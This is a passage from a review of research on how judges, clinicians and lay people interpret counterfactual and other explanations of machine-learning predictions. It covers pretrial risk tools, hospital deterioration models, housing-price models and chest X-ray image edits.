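The judges almost always treated the counterfactuals as updates to the defendant's record. One judge, looking at a counterfactual with one missed court date instead of two, remarked that "he's only got one failure to appear". Another read a counterfactual with a pending charge and wanted to know what the charge was, although it was hypothetical and the tool counts every pending charge the same.

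The two red boxes added to the confusion. The changes contradicted each other when read as facts, because some made the defendant look safer and others more dangerous. One judge declared an impasse, and another asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?"

This error is more basic than the lay people's causal misreading in the previous section, since they at least knew that Tom did not own an office plant. The training did not prevent it. All eight judges made the error, including the four in the second round who had just explained to the researchers what a counterfactual was. Being able to paraphrase an explanation evidently doesn't guarantee reading the next one correctly.

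Yacoby and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals "did not alter the judges' decisions", but this is true only of decisions made after the judges' misreading was corrected. Before that, judges changed their answers to fit the imaginary record. When one judge realised the mistake, they said that their answers before and after the explanation should have been identical, and couldn't remember what they had answered in the earlier cases.

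In a real courtroom, nobody may be there to correct the judge. Yacoby and colleagues warn that if a judge detained someone because of a prior conviction that existed only in a counterfactual, the tool would probably have violated the defendant's right to due process (fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty). Defendants with short records would be most exposed to this, because most of the single changes a counterfactual could make to their records are additions.

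### Setting it aside

Once the researchers explained to confused judges that the changes were hypothetical and were there to show how the tool behaved, the judges stopped considering them. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?", which gave the paper its title. Another said that the defendant was the same person as before, so the decision would be the same too. A third felt even more convinced of having been right, although a list of imaginary records could not confirm that.

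One judge (P4 in the paper) did describe a use for counterfactual explanations. If a single change moved the recommendation far, say from B to E, P4 would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask someone to explain why the tool was so sensitive. This is the reaction the researchers had hoped for. But P4 also said that such a jump would raise the concern that the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough". A judge who reasons this way trusts the tool less and also leans towards stricter conditions for a defendant whose record has not changed.

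P4's other idea was more promising. A judge might think that a defendant's missed court dates from more than two years ago no longer count for much, because he has since been through treatment and turned his life around. The judge could then look up what the tool would have recommended without them. P4 could see doing this at a hearing, with lawyers there to supply the background, but not when deciding on paper.

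### But-for reasoning

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the judges' legal training, rather than a lack of statistical training, caused their trouble. Law students learn counterfactual reasoning in their first year, through the but-for test described earlier. In a negligence case, they imagine a more reasonable action the defendant could have taken and ask whether the plaintiff would still have been harmed.

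The tool's counterfactuals alter the defendant's past instead. By the time of the arrest, he can't change his earlier convictions or missed court dates, and the judge isn't deciding what he might have done. On this account, the judges looked for a change in the defendant's conduct and mistook the counterfactual for a real change. Once they learned that nothing about him had changed, they saw no reason to keep thinking about the counterfactual.

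This is plausible, but one of the paper's own examples counts against it. Many employment discrimination cases depend on whether a manager would have made the same decision if the plaintiff's race or gender had been different. Judges in these cases imagine a change to a characteristic of the person, not to an action, and ask how someone else would have responded. The tool's counterfactuals have almost exactly the same form, with the tool in place of the manager. So judges can reason this way when they have to judge the decision-maker's behaviour, but in a release hearing they don't have to judge the tool's.

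If that is the real difference, the same judges might use the same counterfactuals quite well when asked whether the tool is reliable rather than what to do with a particular defendant. The study didn't test this.

### Was it the screen?

The layout may explain some of the misreading. The researchers put the facts of the case in blue boxes and the tool's outputs in red ones. The counterfactuals went in red boxes because they described the tool, but they mentioned missed court dates and pending charges, which until then had appeared in blue boxes. Calling each change an "option" probably added to the confusion, since the release conditions were also options. One judge complained of being offered "two choices and one set of answers". A list of options may also lack the grammatical cue, "if he had…", from which listeners in Byrne's experiments understood that something had not happened.

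The usual grid might have avoided the problem, because a judge who finds a defendant's cell can also see the neighbouring cells and would be unlikely to think the defendant was in all of them. But the grid shows only what happens when the scores change, not which facts in the record would change them.

The order of events probably mattered too. Each judge announced a decision, received new information, and then had to say whether to revise the decision. In court, information that arrives at that point is normally new evidence, so the judges could reasonably assume that something about the case had changed. The same order may also have led them to ignore the counterfactuals later, because people who have just given reasons for a decision aloud don't readily abandon it. Being told that something is "only hypothetical" can also sound like an instruction to disregard it. Showing the counterfactuals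 alongside the recommendation, before any decision, would be an easy way to test these explanations.

### Were the judges right to ignore them?

A judge has to decide about the actual defendant, and a conviction he doesn't have is no reason to detain him. On this view, the judges followed correct legal practice when they ignored the counterfactual explanations.

A judge must decide on the facts, but it is also a fact that the recommendation depends on a single missed court date. Courts handle facts of this kind in other settings. A lawyer cross-examining an expert witness may ask whether the expert's opinion would be the same if the patient had been ten years younger. Everyone understands that the question is hypothetical, and the answer helps the court decide how firmly the opinion rests on the evidence. Yacoby and colleagues similarly propose letting judges put their own questions to the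 tool, instead of giving them a long list of changes they didn't ask about.

A judge who gives the recommendation little weight also has little reason to care how sensitive it is. Several of the eight judges said they hardly used the tool. They looked first at the charge and whether it involved violence, then glanced over the risk factors. One said that she and her colleagues spent little time on the recommendations and called the tool "totally, totally not valid" for domestic violence. P4, the judge who found a use for counterfactuals, also said they would tend to follow the matrix for consistency when it differed only slightly from their own view. This fits the idea that judges who give the recommendation more weight have more use for counterfactuals, but P4 is only one person. Another judge, who followed the recommendations because of what they had heard in training, had no use for counterfactuals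 either.

Even a judge with a question about the tool might not have found the answer in the counterfactuals. One judge objected that a defendant aged 20 or under with no criminal history had scored 2 for new criminal activity instead of 1. His age probably raised the score, because younger defendants are more often rearrested. The counterfactual "If he had been older, he would have scored 1" would have explained this. But the researchers included only changes that altered the final recommendation, and in New Jersey's matrix, scores of 1 and 2 lead to the same recommendation for a defendant with the lowest score for failure to appear. With a similar matrix, the counterfactuals would have left out his age.

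### How much eight judges can tell us

All eight judges misread the counterfactuals, but eight is a small sample. Even if only 70% of all judges would misread them, everyone in a random sample of eight would do so about 6% of the time. This sample also wasn't random, since the researchers approached some judges directly and found others through them, so the result is even weaker evidence about judges in general.

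The judges decided invented cases on a video call, and their decisions didn't affect whether anyone went to jail. There were also no lawyers to ask about the background, as P4 wanted to do. Thinking aloud is an imperfect record of thinking. People tend to underestimate how much an algorithm influences them, and judges who value their independence have a motive to play down that influence.

The study had no comparison group that saw another kind of explanation, so it can't show whether judges would have used one more than they used the counterfactuals. A judge could not make the same mistake with "The tool recommends D because he missed two court dates", which mentions only things that happened. The misreading may therefore be specific to counterfactuals, but judges may ignore any explanation of advice they don't much rely on.

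Interviews with other judges support the second suggestion. DeMichele and colleagues spoke to judges in three places that adopted the Public Safety Assessment early, and all of them tended to treat it as "one tool among many". Even its admirers saw it mostly as confirming what they had already decided, and recommended it for less experienced colleagues. The judges interviewed wanted the story behind the risk factors, such as whether someone who kept missing court was struggling with addiction. A counterfactual that adds or removes a missed court date has no such story, which may be why the imaginary pending charges bothered the judges shown counterfactuals so much.

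These judges did want to know more about the tool, specifically how accurate it was, which a counterfactual can't tell them. They wanted results from local data, and one wanted to know how often people with a given score come back to court.

Judges may rely on the scores more than these accounts suggest. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and others in which 79% of judges said that they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations, though this agreement doesn't show that the tool changed anyone's mind. Esthappan's own interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts suggest that judges invoke risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that also ease other pressures on them, such as heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Judges could use counterfactuals in the same way, quoting only those from the "more restrictive" box. None of the eight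 judges did so, but their decisions weren't subject to public scrutiny.

We can't tell from the interviews how common the initial misreading is, because they concern the scores and recommendations, not counterfactuals. Later experiments on similar decisions may not help, since the participants may not be judges. For example, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations of AI advice on parole with 48 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. They lacked the professional habit that seems to have mattered here, of deciding only on the facts of a case.

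*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) proposes that AI systems in law should justify their outputs with structured arguments that people can challenge, because this is closest to how legal decisions work. Judges would recognise the format, but the paper offers this as a hypothesis and leaves the question of how legal professionals respond to future research. Counterfactuals also looked like a natural fit for people trained in but-for reasoning, but the fit proved poor when eight judges tried to use them.

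## How do doctors, nurses and pharmacists judge counterfactual explanations?

Doctors and nurses can change many of the facts that a medical model uses. They can give a patient oxygen, or a drug that slows the heart, and the patient's oxygen level or heart rate may change within minutes. Counterfactuals about patients might therefore be more useful to them than counterfactuals about defendants were to the eight judges, who couldn't change a defendant's record. They might also be more dangerous, if doctors and nurses take them as advice on treatment.

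### Three explanations of one patient

The most direct comparison of explanation types is *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (preprint, July 2026). Brown, Oguss and colleagues surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems, who saw predictions from a neural network that estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers had trained the network on 284,302 hospital admissions, using 55 features such as vital signs and laboratory results, recorded at various times.

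The researchers made five synthetic patients by taking real records from the riskiest 5% and changing a few values to raise the risk. A doctor on the team checked that the altered records were realistic. The researchers then used three well-known algorithms to explain the network's prediction for each patient.

Integrated Gradients produced the feature attributions. It compares the patient with a baseline, here the median of 100 patients from the training data. It moves the inputs in small steps from the baseline to the patient's own values, and measures at each step how steeply the prediction rises or falls with each input. An input's score is

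(patient's value − baseline value) × average slope along the way

The slopes are constant for the lender in the first section but vary in a neural network, so the method has to average them. In the paper's worked example, the oxygen the patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission scored 4.5 standard deviations above the average input.

CoMTE produced the counterfactuals by replacing features in the patient's record with the same features from other patients' records. It looks for the fewest replacements that bring the prediction below the 95th percentile of risk, whereas Wachter and colleagues' method minimises the size of the changes. The example patient's counterfactual had four changes: a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen.

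Anchors, the method that produced the rules, looks for conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same, almost regardless of the other inputs. The example patient's rule had four conditions. One was a lactate level above 1.4 at 20.4 hours (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen). The others, all at 25.8 hours, were delivered oxygen above 21%, more than 20 breaths a minute and a heart rate above 92. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so any extra oxygen met the oxygen condition.

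### What the clinicians preferred

For each patient, participants ranked the five features they thought best indicated high risk. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order, and could revise their ranking after each. They also rated their agreement with three statements about each explanation, from −2 (disagree strongly) to 2 (agree strongly): that it had increased their trust in the model's predictions, that it had increased their understanding of how the model makes them, and that they understood the explanation itself.

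| Average per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased model understanding (self-rated) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation (self-rated) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features whose rank changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions came first on all four measures. After adjusting for differences between participants, cases and presentation order, Brown and colleagues estimated that attributions led counterfactuals by 0.17 points for trust, 0.18 for model understanding, 0.23 for understanding the explanation, and 0.31 for ranking changes. These leads are unlikely to be due to chance (the largest p-value is .010), but they aren't large. The lead in trust is about a fifth of the typical spread in the answers.

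At the end, participants rated each type of explanation as a whole. Attributions still had the highest average ratings, but their lead was statistically reliable only for how much participants felt an explanation had influenced them. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because one answer per type gives less statistical power than five. Rules were now rated almost as easy to understand as attributions (0.82 against 0.85), while counterfactuals scored 0.55.

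The written comments were harsher. Of the 23 comments on counterfactuals, 15 were negative, 4 were positive and 4 were mixed. Of the 24 comments on attributions, 15 were positive. The researchers coded the comments for tone rather than reasons, so it isn't clear what people disliked.

Even so, 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, the same number as included attributions. Clinicians may dislike a counterfactual on its own but find it useful alongside other explanations. Brown and colleagues recommend using attributions as the main explanation and the other types as supplements.

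### Nurses and physicians

Physicians rated explanations as more important than nurses did. On the same scale from −2 to 2, physicians' average rose from 1.50 before the cases to 1.89 afterwards (p = .017), equivalent to about seven physicians each moving up one step. Nurses' average was 1.0 both times.

Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians have more use for explanations because they diagnose patients and plan treatment, while nurses more often follow protocols that an explanation is unlikely to change. They cite earlier work by Barda and colleagues, in which physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly. Brown and colleagues' suggestion is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. A reliable change in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the two groups changed by different amounts. Also, 16 of the 21 nurses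 worked in Wisconsin, while most of the physicians worked in Chicago, so part of the difference could be between hospitals.

Profession had no reliable effect on the trust ratings or the ranking changes. There is evidence that the two professions differ in how much they value explanations in general, but not that they differ in which type suits them.

### How far to trust the ranking of types

Each attribution included every feature used in the counterfactual and the rule for that patient, and usually some more. It showed the five highest-scoring features plus any others that those two explanations used, for a total of 5 to 7. Counterfactuals showed 3 to 5 features, and rules had 2 to 6 conditions.

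This matters most for the ranking changes, the only one of the four measures that didn't depend on participants' opinions of the explanation. Participants had to list the five most important features, and an attribution nearly gives them that list because it scores at least five features. A counterfactual that alters three features can't fill the list and doesn't show which of the three matters most. A fairer test would show the same features in all three explanations, or use a task that doesn't resemble any of them.

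It also isn't clear that changing the ranking is good. Participants ranked signs that the patient was at risk, while the explanations described what had affected the model. Anyone who revised their ranking let a statement about the model change their view of the patient. That may be sensible when the model has learned something the clinician overlooked, but the study had no correct ranking to check the revisions against.

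The other three measures were ratings. For the measure Brown and colleagues call model understanding, participants rated how well they felt they understood, but were not asked to predict the network's output for a new patient. In the drink-driving experiments, people's ratings were a poor guide to how well they could predict the system's output. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may not match objective measures.

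The model correctly classified all five patients as high-risk. No participant had to reject a wrong prediction, so the study can't show whether the extra trust would have helped or harmed anyone. It also didn't measure patient outcomes. The survey took 48 minutes on average, and 23 of the 62 people who started it didn't finish. If those who dropped out had the least patience for explanations, the ratings are too favourable to all three types.

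Presentation may have mattered as well. Participants in Brown and colleagues' survey saw attributions as red bars on charts of each feature over time, counterfactuals as dotted lines on similar charts, and rules as text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared two attribution methods for a cancer-risk tool, with medical students and members of the public. People reported better comprehension and more trust with the simpler method, but it did better than the other method's charts only when it was presented as text. The advantage seemed to come from a preference for text. A counterfactual written as one sentence might therefore have done better in Brown and colleagues' survey than four charts with dotted lines, although the rules were text and did no better than the counterfactuals.

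### What paediatricians asked for

Six experienced Dutch paediatricians were similarly unenthusiastic about counterfactuals, with one exception. In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) gave the doctors the invented case of a seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). All six thought ADHD the likely diagnosis. They then imagined a computer system that either agreed with them or found nothing abnormal, and rated 20 kinds of information it could give them from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important).

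Most of the 20 scored highly. "The likely diagnosis if feature X had not been A but B", which is a plain counterfactual, was one of five with a median of 3 or lower in at least one of the two situations. The value at which a feature would have changed the diagnosis did better. Seven items got a 5 from most of the paediatricians and a 4 from the rest, whether or not the system agreed with them:

- the information the system had used
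- the evidence for the diagnosis
- the evidence against it
- other possible diagnoses
- how certain the system was
- what further information would make it more certain
- how well it had performed on similar cases

The sixth of these is a kind of counterfactual, and the researchers label it as one when they design a screen for it. It tells the doctor which missing fact about the real Miriam would settle the matter, such as her answers to questions about impulsiveness, rather than describing a different Miriam. The doctor can then find out that fact. This suggests that clinicians may object less to "what if" questions than to imaginary patients, just as the judges objected to imaginary defendants.

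In a second session, the same six people rated twelve mock-up screens. Nearly all found each screen understandable, but one did not understand the counterfactual screen and another did not understand the table of the system's accuracy. The paediatricians said in interviews that they valued being able to weigh the evidence for and against several diagnoses. They expected to need less explanation as they got to know the system, but thought the evidence for and against would stay important.

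Schoonderwoerd and colleagues made the screens by hand, without a working model. They report medians without statistical tests because the study was exploratory, and six participants would have been too few for meaningful tests anyway. The paediatricians' preferences also varied widely. For explanations they would give to colleagues and parents, one paediatrician's median rating of counterfactual information was 4 and another's was 2.

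### Prescriptions with right and wrong advice

Clinicians have also judged counterfactuals more favourably. In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) studied 41 medical practitioners, all frequent users of decision-support software, as they reviewed chemotherapy prescriptions. According to YangLu's *Clinical decision support*, participants opened a patient's profile in a mock-up of a familiar tool, saw whether the AI recommended accepting or rejecting the prescription, and then confirmed or rejected it themselves. Only some of the recommendations were correct.

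Each participant worked with every kind of explanation. A recommendation came with a counterfactual, examples of similar cases, a local explanation (the reasons for that recommendation), a global explanation (the model's general logic), or no explanation. Participants found counterfactuals and examples easier to understand than local and global explanations (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review that includes the study). They did not think the AI more competent with one kind than another.

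This seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that counterfactuals were harder to understand than attributions. The difference may be due to the tasks: a short "if" statement suits a decision to approve or reject one prescription, whereas Brown and colleagues' counterfactuals changed several vital signs at once over many hours. Neither study is enough to rank the explanation types for clinicians in general.

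Practitioners were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. The explanations therefore risked increasing over-reliance.

*Explainable recommendation*, an earlier study by Naiseh and colleagues, shows how this could happen. The team watched 16 physicians and pharmacists think aloud about prescribing decisions in oncology. Some skipped the explanations because they weren't interested, didn't want the delay, or found them repetitive, complicated or irrelevant. Others misunderstood the explanations, or looked in them only for confirmation of what they already thought. None of this would help them catch a mistake. In design sessions with eight participants, the team developed possible remedies, such as making users confirm a decision before it takes effect and showing them a view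 that challenges their own. These remedies require more effort from users, some of whom already skipped explanations to save time.

The 41 practitioners in the later study also complained of extra work. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) reports that they wanted guidance on how to interpret explanations, and information about the data behind the AI and how recently its developers had trained it. It also describes a separate study in which pathologists wanted to know how conservative or liberal an AI tool was in its decisions. A counterfactual about a single patient doesn't answer questions like these. The judges who wanted to know how accurate their risk scores were had the same difficulty.

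### When explanations raise trust, lower it or leave it alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 publications and found only ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations raised trust in five studies, could raise or lower it in two, both by Naiseh and colleagues, and had no clear effect in the other three. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and the review mentions counterfactuals only in describing the two studies by Naiseh's team.

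Trust tended to rise when explanations were clear, short and relevant to clinical work. In one of the ten studies, pathologists saw which areas of an image had led to a prediction, and 70% agreed that this increased their trust, while about 10% disagreed. Complicated or contradictory explanations could lower trust.

Trust and performance didn't always change together. In a chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, marks showing where to look made no meaningful difference to physicians' confidence in their diagnoses. Emergency and internal medicine physicians diagnosed more accurately with the marks, but there was no reliable benefit for radiologists. None of the ten studies tried to determine how much trust was appropriate.

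*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) is a small case study based on interviews with five of the nine psychologists who screen patients at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists tried a model that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient. Each prediction came with feature attributions for and against it and plots of its uncertainty, but no counterfactuals. They began to trust the model, but their trust then stopped growing.

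The psychologists viewed the model more favourably when its explanations resembled their own reasoning. One fictional patient was afraid of bridges but had low questionnaire totals, so several psychologists were unsure what to recommend. The model predicted a specific phobia, and the explanation pointed to an answer some of them had missed, in which he reported having one. The explanation worked as intended because it sent them back to a fact in the record that anyone could check.

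The psychologists also trusted the model because it agreed with them, which is a weaker reason. "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", one said, before wondering whether both might be wrong. Kelly and colleagues note the risk of confirmation bias. The psychologists hadn't seen evidence of the model's accuracy and wanted it before relying on the model in practice. Even then, they would use it to send clear cases on to an interview but not to turn anyone away.

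Trust did not grow when the explanation cited a demographic detail with no apparent causal connection to the prediction. One psychologist complained that the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". Kelly and colleagues suggest adding "what-if" plots, which show how the model's score changes when the user varies one input and holds the others constant.

Such a plot is a series of counterfactuals, and it would show a clinician where the decision boundary lies for that patient. It would also show how much the score depends on, say, the patient's age, but not why age should matter. If a smooth curve makes a correlation look like a mechanism, clinicians may start to trust the score despite having good reason not to.

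### "If the heart rate had been lower"

Clinicians routinely treat patients towards numerical targets, such as a blood pressure or blood sugar level. So a clinician who reads that a patient's predicted risk would have been lower with a lower heart rate may naturally take this as an instruction to lower the heart rate.

If a patient's heart is racing because of pain, treating the pain will slow it and help the patient. But if the patient is bleeding, the heart beats faster to make up for the lost blood. Replacing the blood slows the heart and treats the problem, while a drug that only slows the heart may make things worse. A counterfactual explanation based on a lower heart rate is equally true in each case and does not distinguish between these treatments.

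The example patient in Brown and colleagues' paper shows the problem more clearly, because one of the four changes was a reduction in delivered oxygen. Suppose that 30 of every 100 ward patients on extra oxygen deteriorate, compared with 5 of every 100 breathing ordinary air. Extra oxygen is a valid warning sign for a model to use, since staff give it to patients who are struggling to breathe. But turning the oxygen down would probably raise those patients' risk above 30%, while the model's estimate would fall, at least until the harm showed up in other measurements.

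Hardly any nurse or doctor would make that mistake, because they know why the patient is on oxygen. Their training helps less when the suggested change is plausible. The same explanation included a higher blood pressure, which clinicians can produce with drugs and fluids, but whether they should depends on why the pressure is low. Even a well-chosen treatment couldn't produce the record that the counterfactual describes, because CoMTE replaces a feature's whole history, including hours that have already passed. Nurses may be more prone to this misreading than physicians if, as Barda and colleagues found, they look to explanations for something to act on.

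None of these studies tested whether clinicians read counterfactuals as treatment targets. Brown and colleagues asked which features indicated risk, not what participants would do next. The paediatricians were considering a diagnosis, the prescribers confirmed or rejected a prescription, and the psychologists saw no counterfactuals. Tešić and Hahn asked lay people whether they would recommend that Tom acquire each feature, and this question could easily be adapted for clinicians. Researchers could show clinicians the same features as a counterfactual or as an attribution, ask what they would order for the patient, and count how many orders were meant to change a feature's value rather than treat its cause.

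## Which form of explanation do people understand and trust most?

Counterfactual explanations take several forms. A developer has to choose whether to give one value or a range, one remedy or several, the smallest change or a more typical one, and a better outcome or a worse one. Researchers who compare counterfactuals with other explanations have already made these choices, often without testing them.

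### A single value or a range

Suppose a model predicts a price of €400,000 for a house with 120 m² of living space, and each square metre adds €2,000 to its prediction. A point counterfactual gives one value: "If the house had 95 m² of living space, the AI would have predicted €350,000." An interval counterfactual gives a range: "If the house had between 85 and 95 m², the AI would have predicted €350,000 or less."

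Giving a range adds little when only the size of the house changes, since most people would guess that an even smaller house is cheaper still. A range is more useful when several features change at once. "Between 95 and 105 m², with a garden of 30 to 50 m²" means that every combination within those limits would lower the prediction far enough. To guarantee this, the algorithm has to find a whole region of inputs beyond the threshold, and the middle of that region is further from the real house than the nearest single point beyond the threshold.

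In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms in an online experiment with 236 people, who each received point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature attributions or no explanation. The AI predicted the prices of houses from a synthetic dataset based on the Dutch housing market. It was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used ten features. Every counterfactual described a house for which the AI would have predicted a price €50,000 lower. All participants did three tasks in the same order.

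| Task | What participants saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the real price of 20 houses | The house's features, the AI's prediction and any explanation | Only the interval group did better than the group without explanations |
| Estimate the real price and the AI's prediction for 20 more | The features, with the AI's prediction and any explanation shown afterwards | No difference between groups |
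| Let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves, for 30 more | The features, with three of the ten hidden in half the cases | The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when it could see every feature |

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, although they write that their results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations". In the first task, intervals reduced people's errors by 0.164 on the study's scale compared with no explanation, points by 0.123 and attributions by 0.097. The gap between intervals and points is a third of the gap between points and no explanation, and even that larger gap could be due to chance (p = .079).

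The paper treats the first task as a test of model understanding, but participants could see the AI's prediction. In the third task, people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI, so anyone who stayed close to the AI's figure in the first task would probably have done better, even without understanding the model. Intervals may have only made people more willing to follow the AI, which could explain the results of both tasks. Asking people to predict the AI's output tests model understanding more directly, and no form of explanation helped them do that.

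When the researchers hid three features, participants in every group chose the AI more than half the time, at similar rates. People who lack information may turn to an AI whether or not they received explanations of its earlier predictions.

The paper also defines the target price inconsistently, both as €50,000 below the AI's prediction and as €50,000 below the real price. If the researchers used the real price, the counterfactuals revealed information about it that attributions did not. Suppose the AI valued a house at €400,000 when it was really worth €440,000. The target would have been €390,000, which the house could reach with a small change. A participant who noticed that small changes went with underestimates could have corrected the AI's figure.

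### Several remedies, or one for several people

A range shows that more than one value of a feature would work, but not that changing a different feature would work just as well. People need several counterfactuals to learn that. Upadhyay and colleagues' internship experiments suggest that a second counterfactual helps, but the researchers didn't directly compare one with two.

Röber and colleagues leave sets of counterfactuals to future research. They warn that some methods for generating these sets don't guarantee that every counterfactual would change the output. An applicant who acts on an invalid one wastes her effort, and she can't tell beforehand which ones are valid.

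*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* proposes giving one explanation for several similar predictions. Suppose the lender from the first section refuses three people: one who earns £30,000 and wants to borrow £20,000, one who earns £25,000 and wants £17,000, and one who earns £35,000 and wants £21,000. Their individual counterfactuals are to borrow £3,000, £2,000 and £2,000 less. A group counterfactual could be that all three would have been approved if each had asked for £3,000 less.

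With the group explanation, readers don't have to work out what the three cases have in common. But if the applicants followed it, two of the three would give up £1,000 more than they need to. It therefore suits a loan officer or a farmer who wants to see a pattern better than it suits the applicants.

### Near or typical, better or worse

Players of the Alien Zoo game learned more from the nearest counterfactuals than from plausible ones, which resembled real data, but they don't seem to have noticed the difference. When Kuhl and colleagues asked players whether they understood the feedback, the average answer was 3.98 for the nearest counterfactuals and 4.12 for the plausible ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also gave similar answers about whether they needed help to understand the feedback and whether it came at a good time, so the questionnaire alone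 would not have shown a developer which type helped players learn more.

The published averages imply that only 40 people answered in one group and 34 in the other, so the questionnaire could have missed a modest difference in ratings.

The Bielefeld team also tested whether the direction of the change matters. In *For Better or Worse* (2023), 161 people tried to work out how an automated system behaved from its predictions, and most of them also saw counterfactuals. Upward counterfactuals helped most, and a mixture of upward and downward ones also improved performance compared with downward ones alone or no explanation.

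The paper attributes this to "regulatory fit", meaning that an explanation works best when its direction matches the task. Players trying to improve a result can use an example of a better one. If this is right, downward counterfactuals might do better when the task is to avoid a loss. For instance, a borrower who already has a loan may want to know which changes in her circumstances would lead the lender to refuse her next time.

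### "Even if"

In *"Even if" Explanations*, Aryal and Keane (2023) class semifactuals as a subtype of counterfactual that AI researchers have studied less than cognitive scientists have. The semifactual in the first section was for an applicant the lender had refused, but semifactuals may be more useful to people who have been approved.

Suppose an applicant earns £30,000, asks to borrow £15,000 and gets the loan. The lender could explain the decision with a semifactual, "Even if you had asked for £17,000, we would have approved the loan," or with a downward counterfactual, "If you had asked for more than £17,000, we would have refused." Both put the limit at £17,000, but the semifactual emphasises that she could have borrowed more, while the counterfactual emphasises how close she came to being refused.

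*The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023) reports what it calls the first user test to compare semifactual and counterfactual explanations directly. Participants read about six people's loan applications, of which a bank had accepted three and refused three, and rated how useful the explanations were. They found semifactuals more useful than counterfactuals after an acceptance (p < .005) and preferred counterfactuals after a refusal. The study must have been small, because the researchers paid participants $12 an hour and $35 in total, which covers just under three hours. It measured participants' opinions but not what they learned.

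*On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020) recommends semifactuals for bad news, such as a loan refusal or a devastating diagnosis, because psychologists have found that they cause less negative emotion than counterfactuals. The preference for counterfactuals after a refusal complicates this recommendation, but both findings can be true. Telling an applicant "Even if you had asked for slightly less, we would still have refused" may stop her from blaming herself without helping her get a loan.

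### Pictures that people change and pictures that machines change

A computer can explain a decision about an image by showing an altered version of the image instead of using words. Delaney and colleagues tested whether algorithms alter images as people would. In two studies, they gave people handwritten digits and quick doodles that an AI had misclassified, and asked them to edit the images to show what would have led to the right answer. They then ran several counterfactual algorithms on the same images.

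The researchers compared the edits by three standards, each of which some developers regard as the mark of a plausible counterfactual:

- how close the new image is to the original
- how much it resembles real images
- how close it is to a prototype, meaning a highly typical example of the new class

People made larger changes than the nearest-change algorithm did, and their altered examples were closer to prototypes. If an AI mistook a sloppy 4 for a 9, for example, a person might redraw it as a clear 4, while an algorithm might adjust only a few pixels.

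Delaney and colleagues found that people produce counterfactuals based on prototypes, and concluded that people prefer them. But people may not prefer the same kind when someone else does the explaining. The participants would also have found it hard to make faint changes to scattered pixels by hand, as an algorithm can. The Alien Zoo players, who did better with the nearest examples, were comparing short lists of plants, where a small difference is easier to see than in an image.

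Algorithms that generate more realistic alternatives can fail to produce an explanation at all. One algorithm that Delaney and colleagues tested uses a network trained to generate realistic images, and in earlier research it had produced no explanation for 22% of handwritten digits.

Showing people an altered example can also interfere with what they are trying to learn. A participant in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, worried that a counterfactual example "will make me remember the wrong thing". The paper warns that such examples can confuse people about similar cases, especially when the task is recognising something, and suggests showing them only on request.

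### X-rays with the pneumonia removed

Lay people did well with altered images in a medical task. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, built a system that redraws a chest X-ray so that a classifier changes its answer. It trains two networks together, one to turn pneumonia into healthy lungs and the other to do the reverse. Training penalises them for

- producing images that other networks can tell from real X-rays
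- failing to restore the original when an image goes through one network and then the other
- altering an image that already belongs to the target class
- failing to change the classifier's answer

The researchers added the last of these to an existing method. For an X-ray x that shows pneumonia, the penalty is

‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖²

where G(x) is the redrawn image and C gives the classifier's probabilities for pneumonia and for healthy lungs. The penalty falls to zero only when the classifier is certain that the lungs are healthy. Unlike a nearest counterfactual, the new image therefore goes well past the decision boundary. Mertes and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted changes that lay people could see. They suspect that experts would find the changes exaggerated.

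The redrawn images changed the classifier's answer 95% of the time, compared with 38% for the existing method. But for X-rays labelled as pneumonia, about one in eight of the redrawn images kept the original classification and so weren't counterfactuals.

In the user study, 118 people predicted the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays. Only eight of them had any experience in health care. A slider gradually changed each X-ray into either the redrawn version or a copy with a heat map, which highlights the areas that influenced the classifier. Two groups saw heat maps, one group's made with LIME and the other's with LRP, both popular attribution methods.

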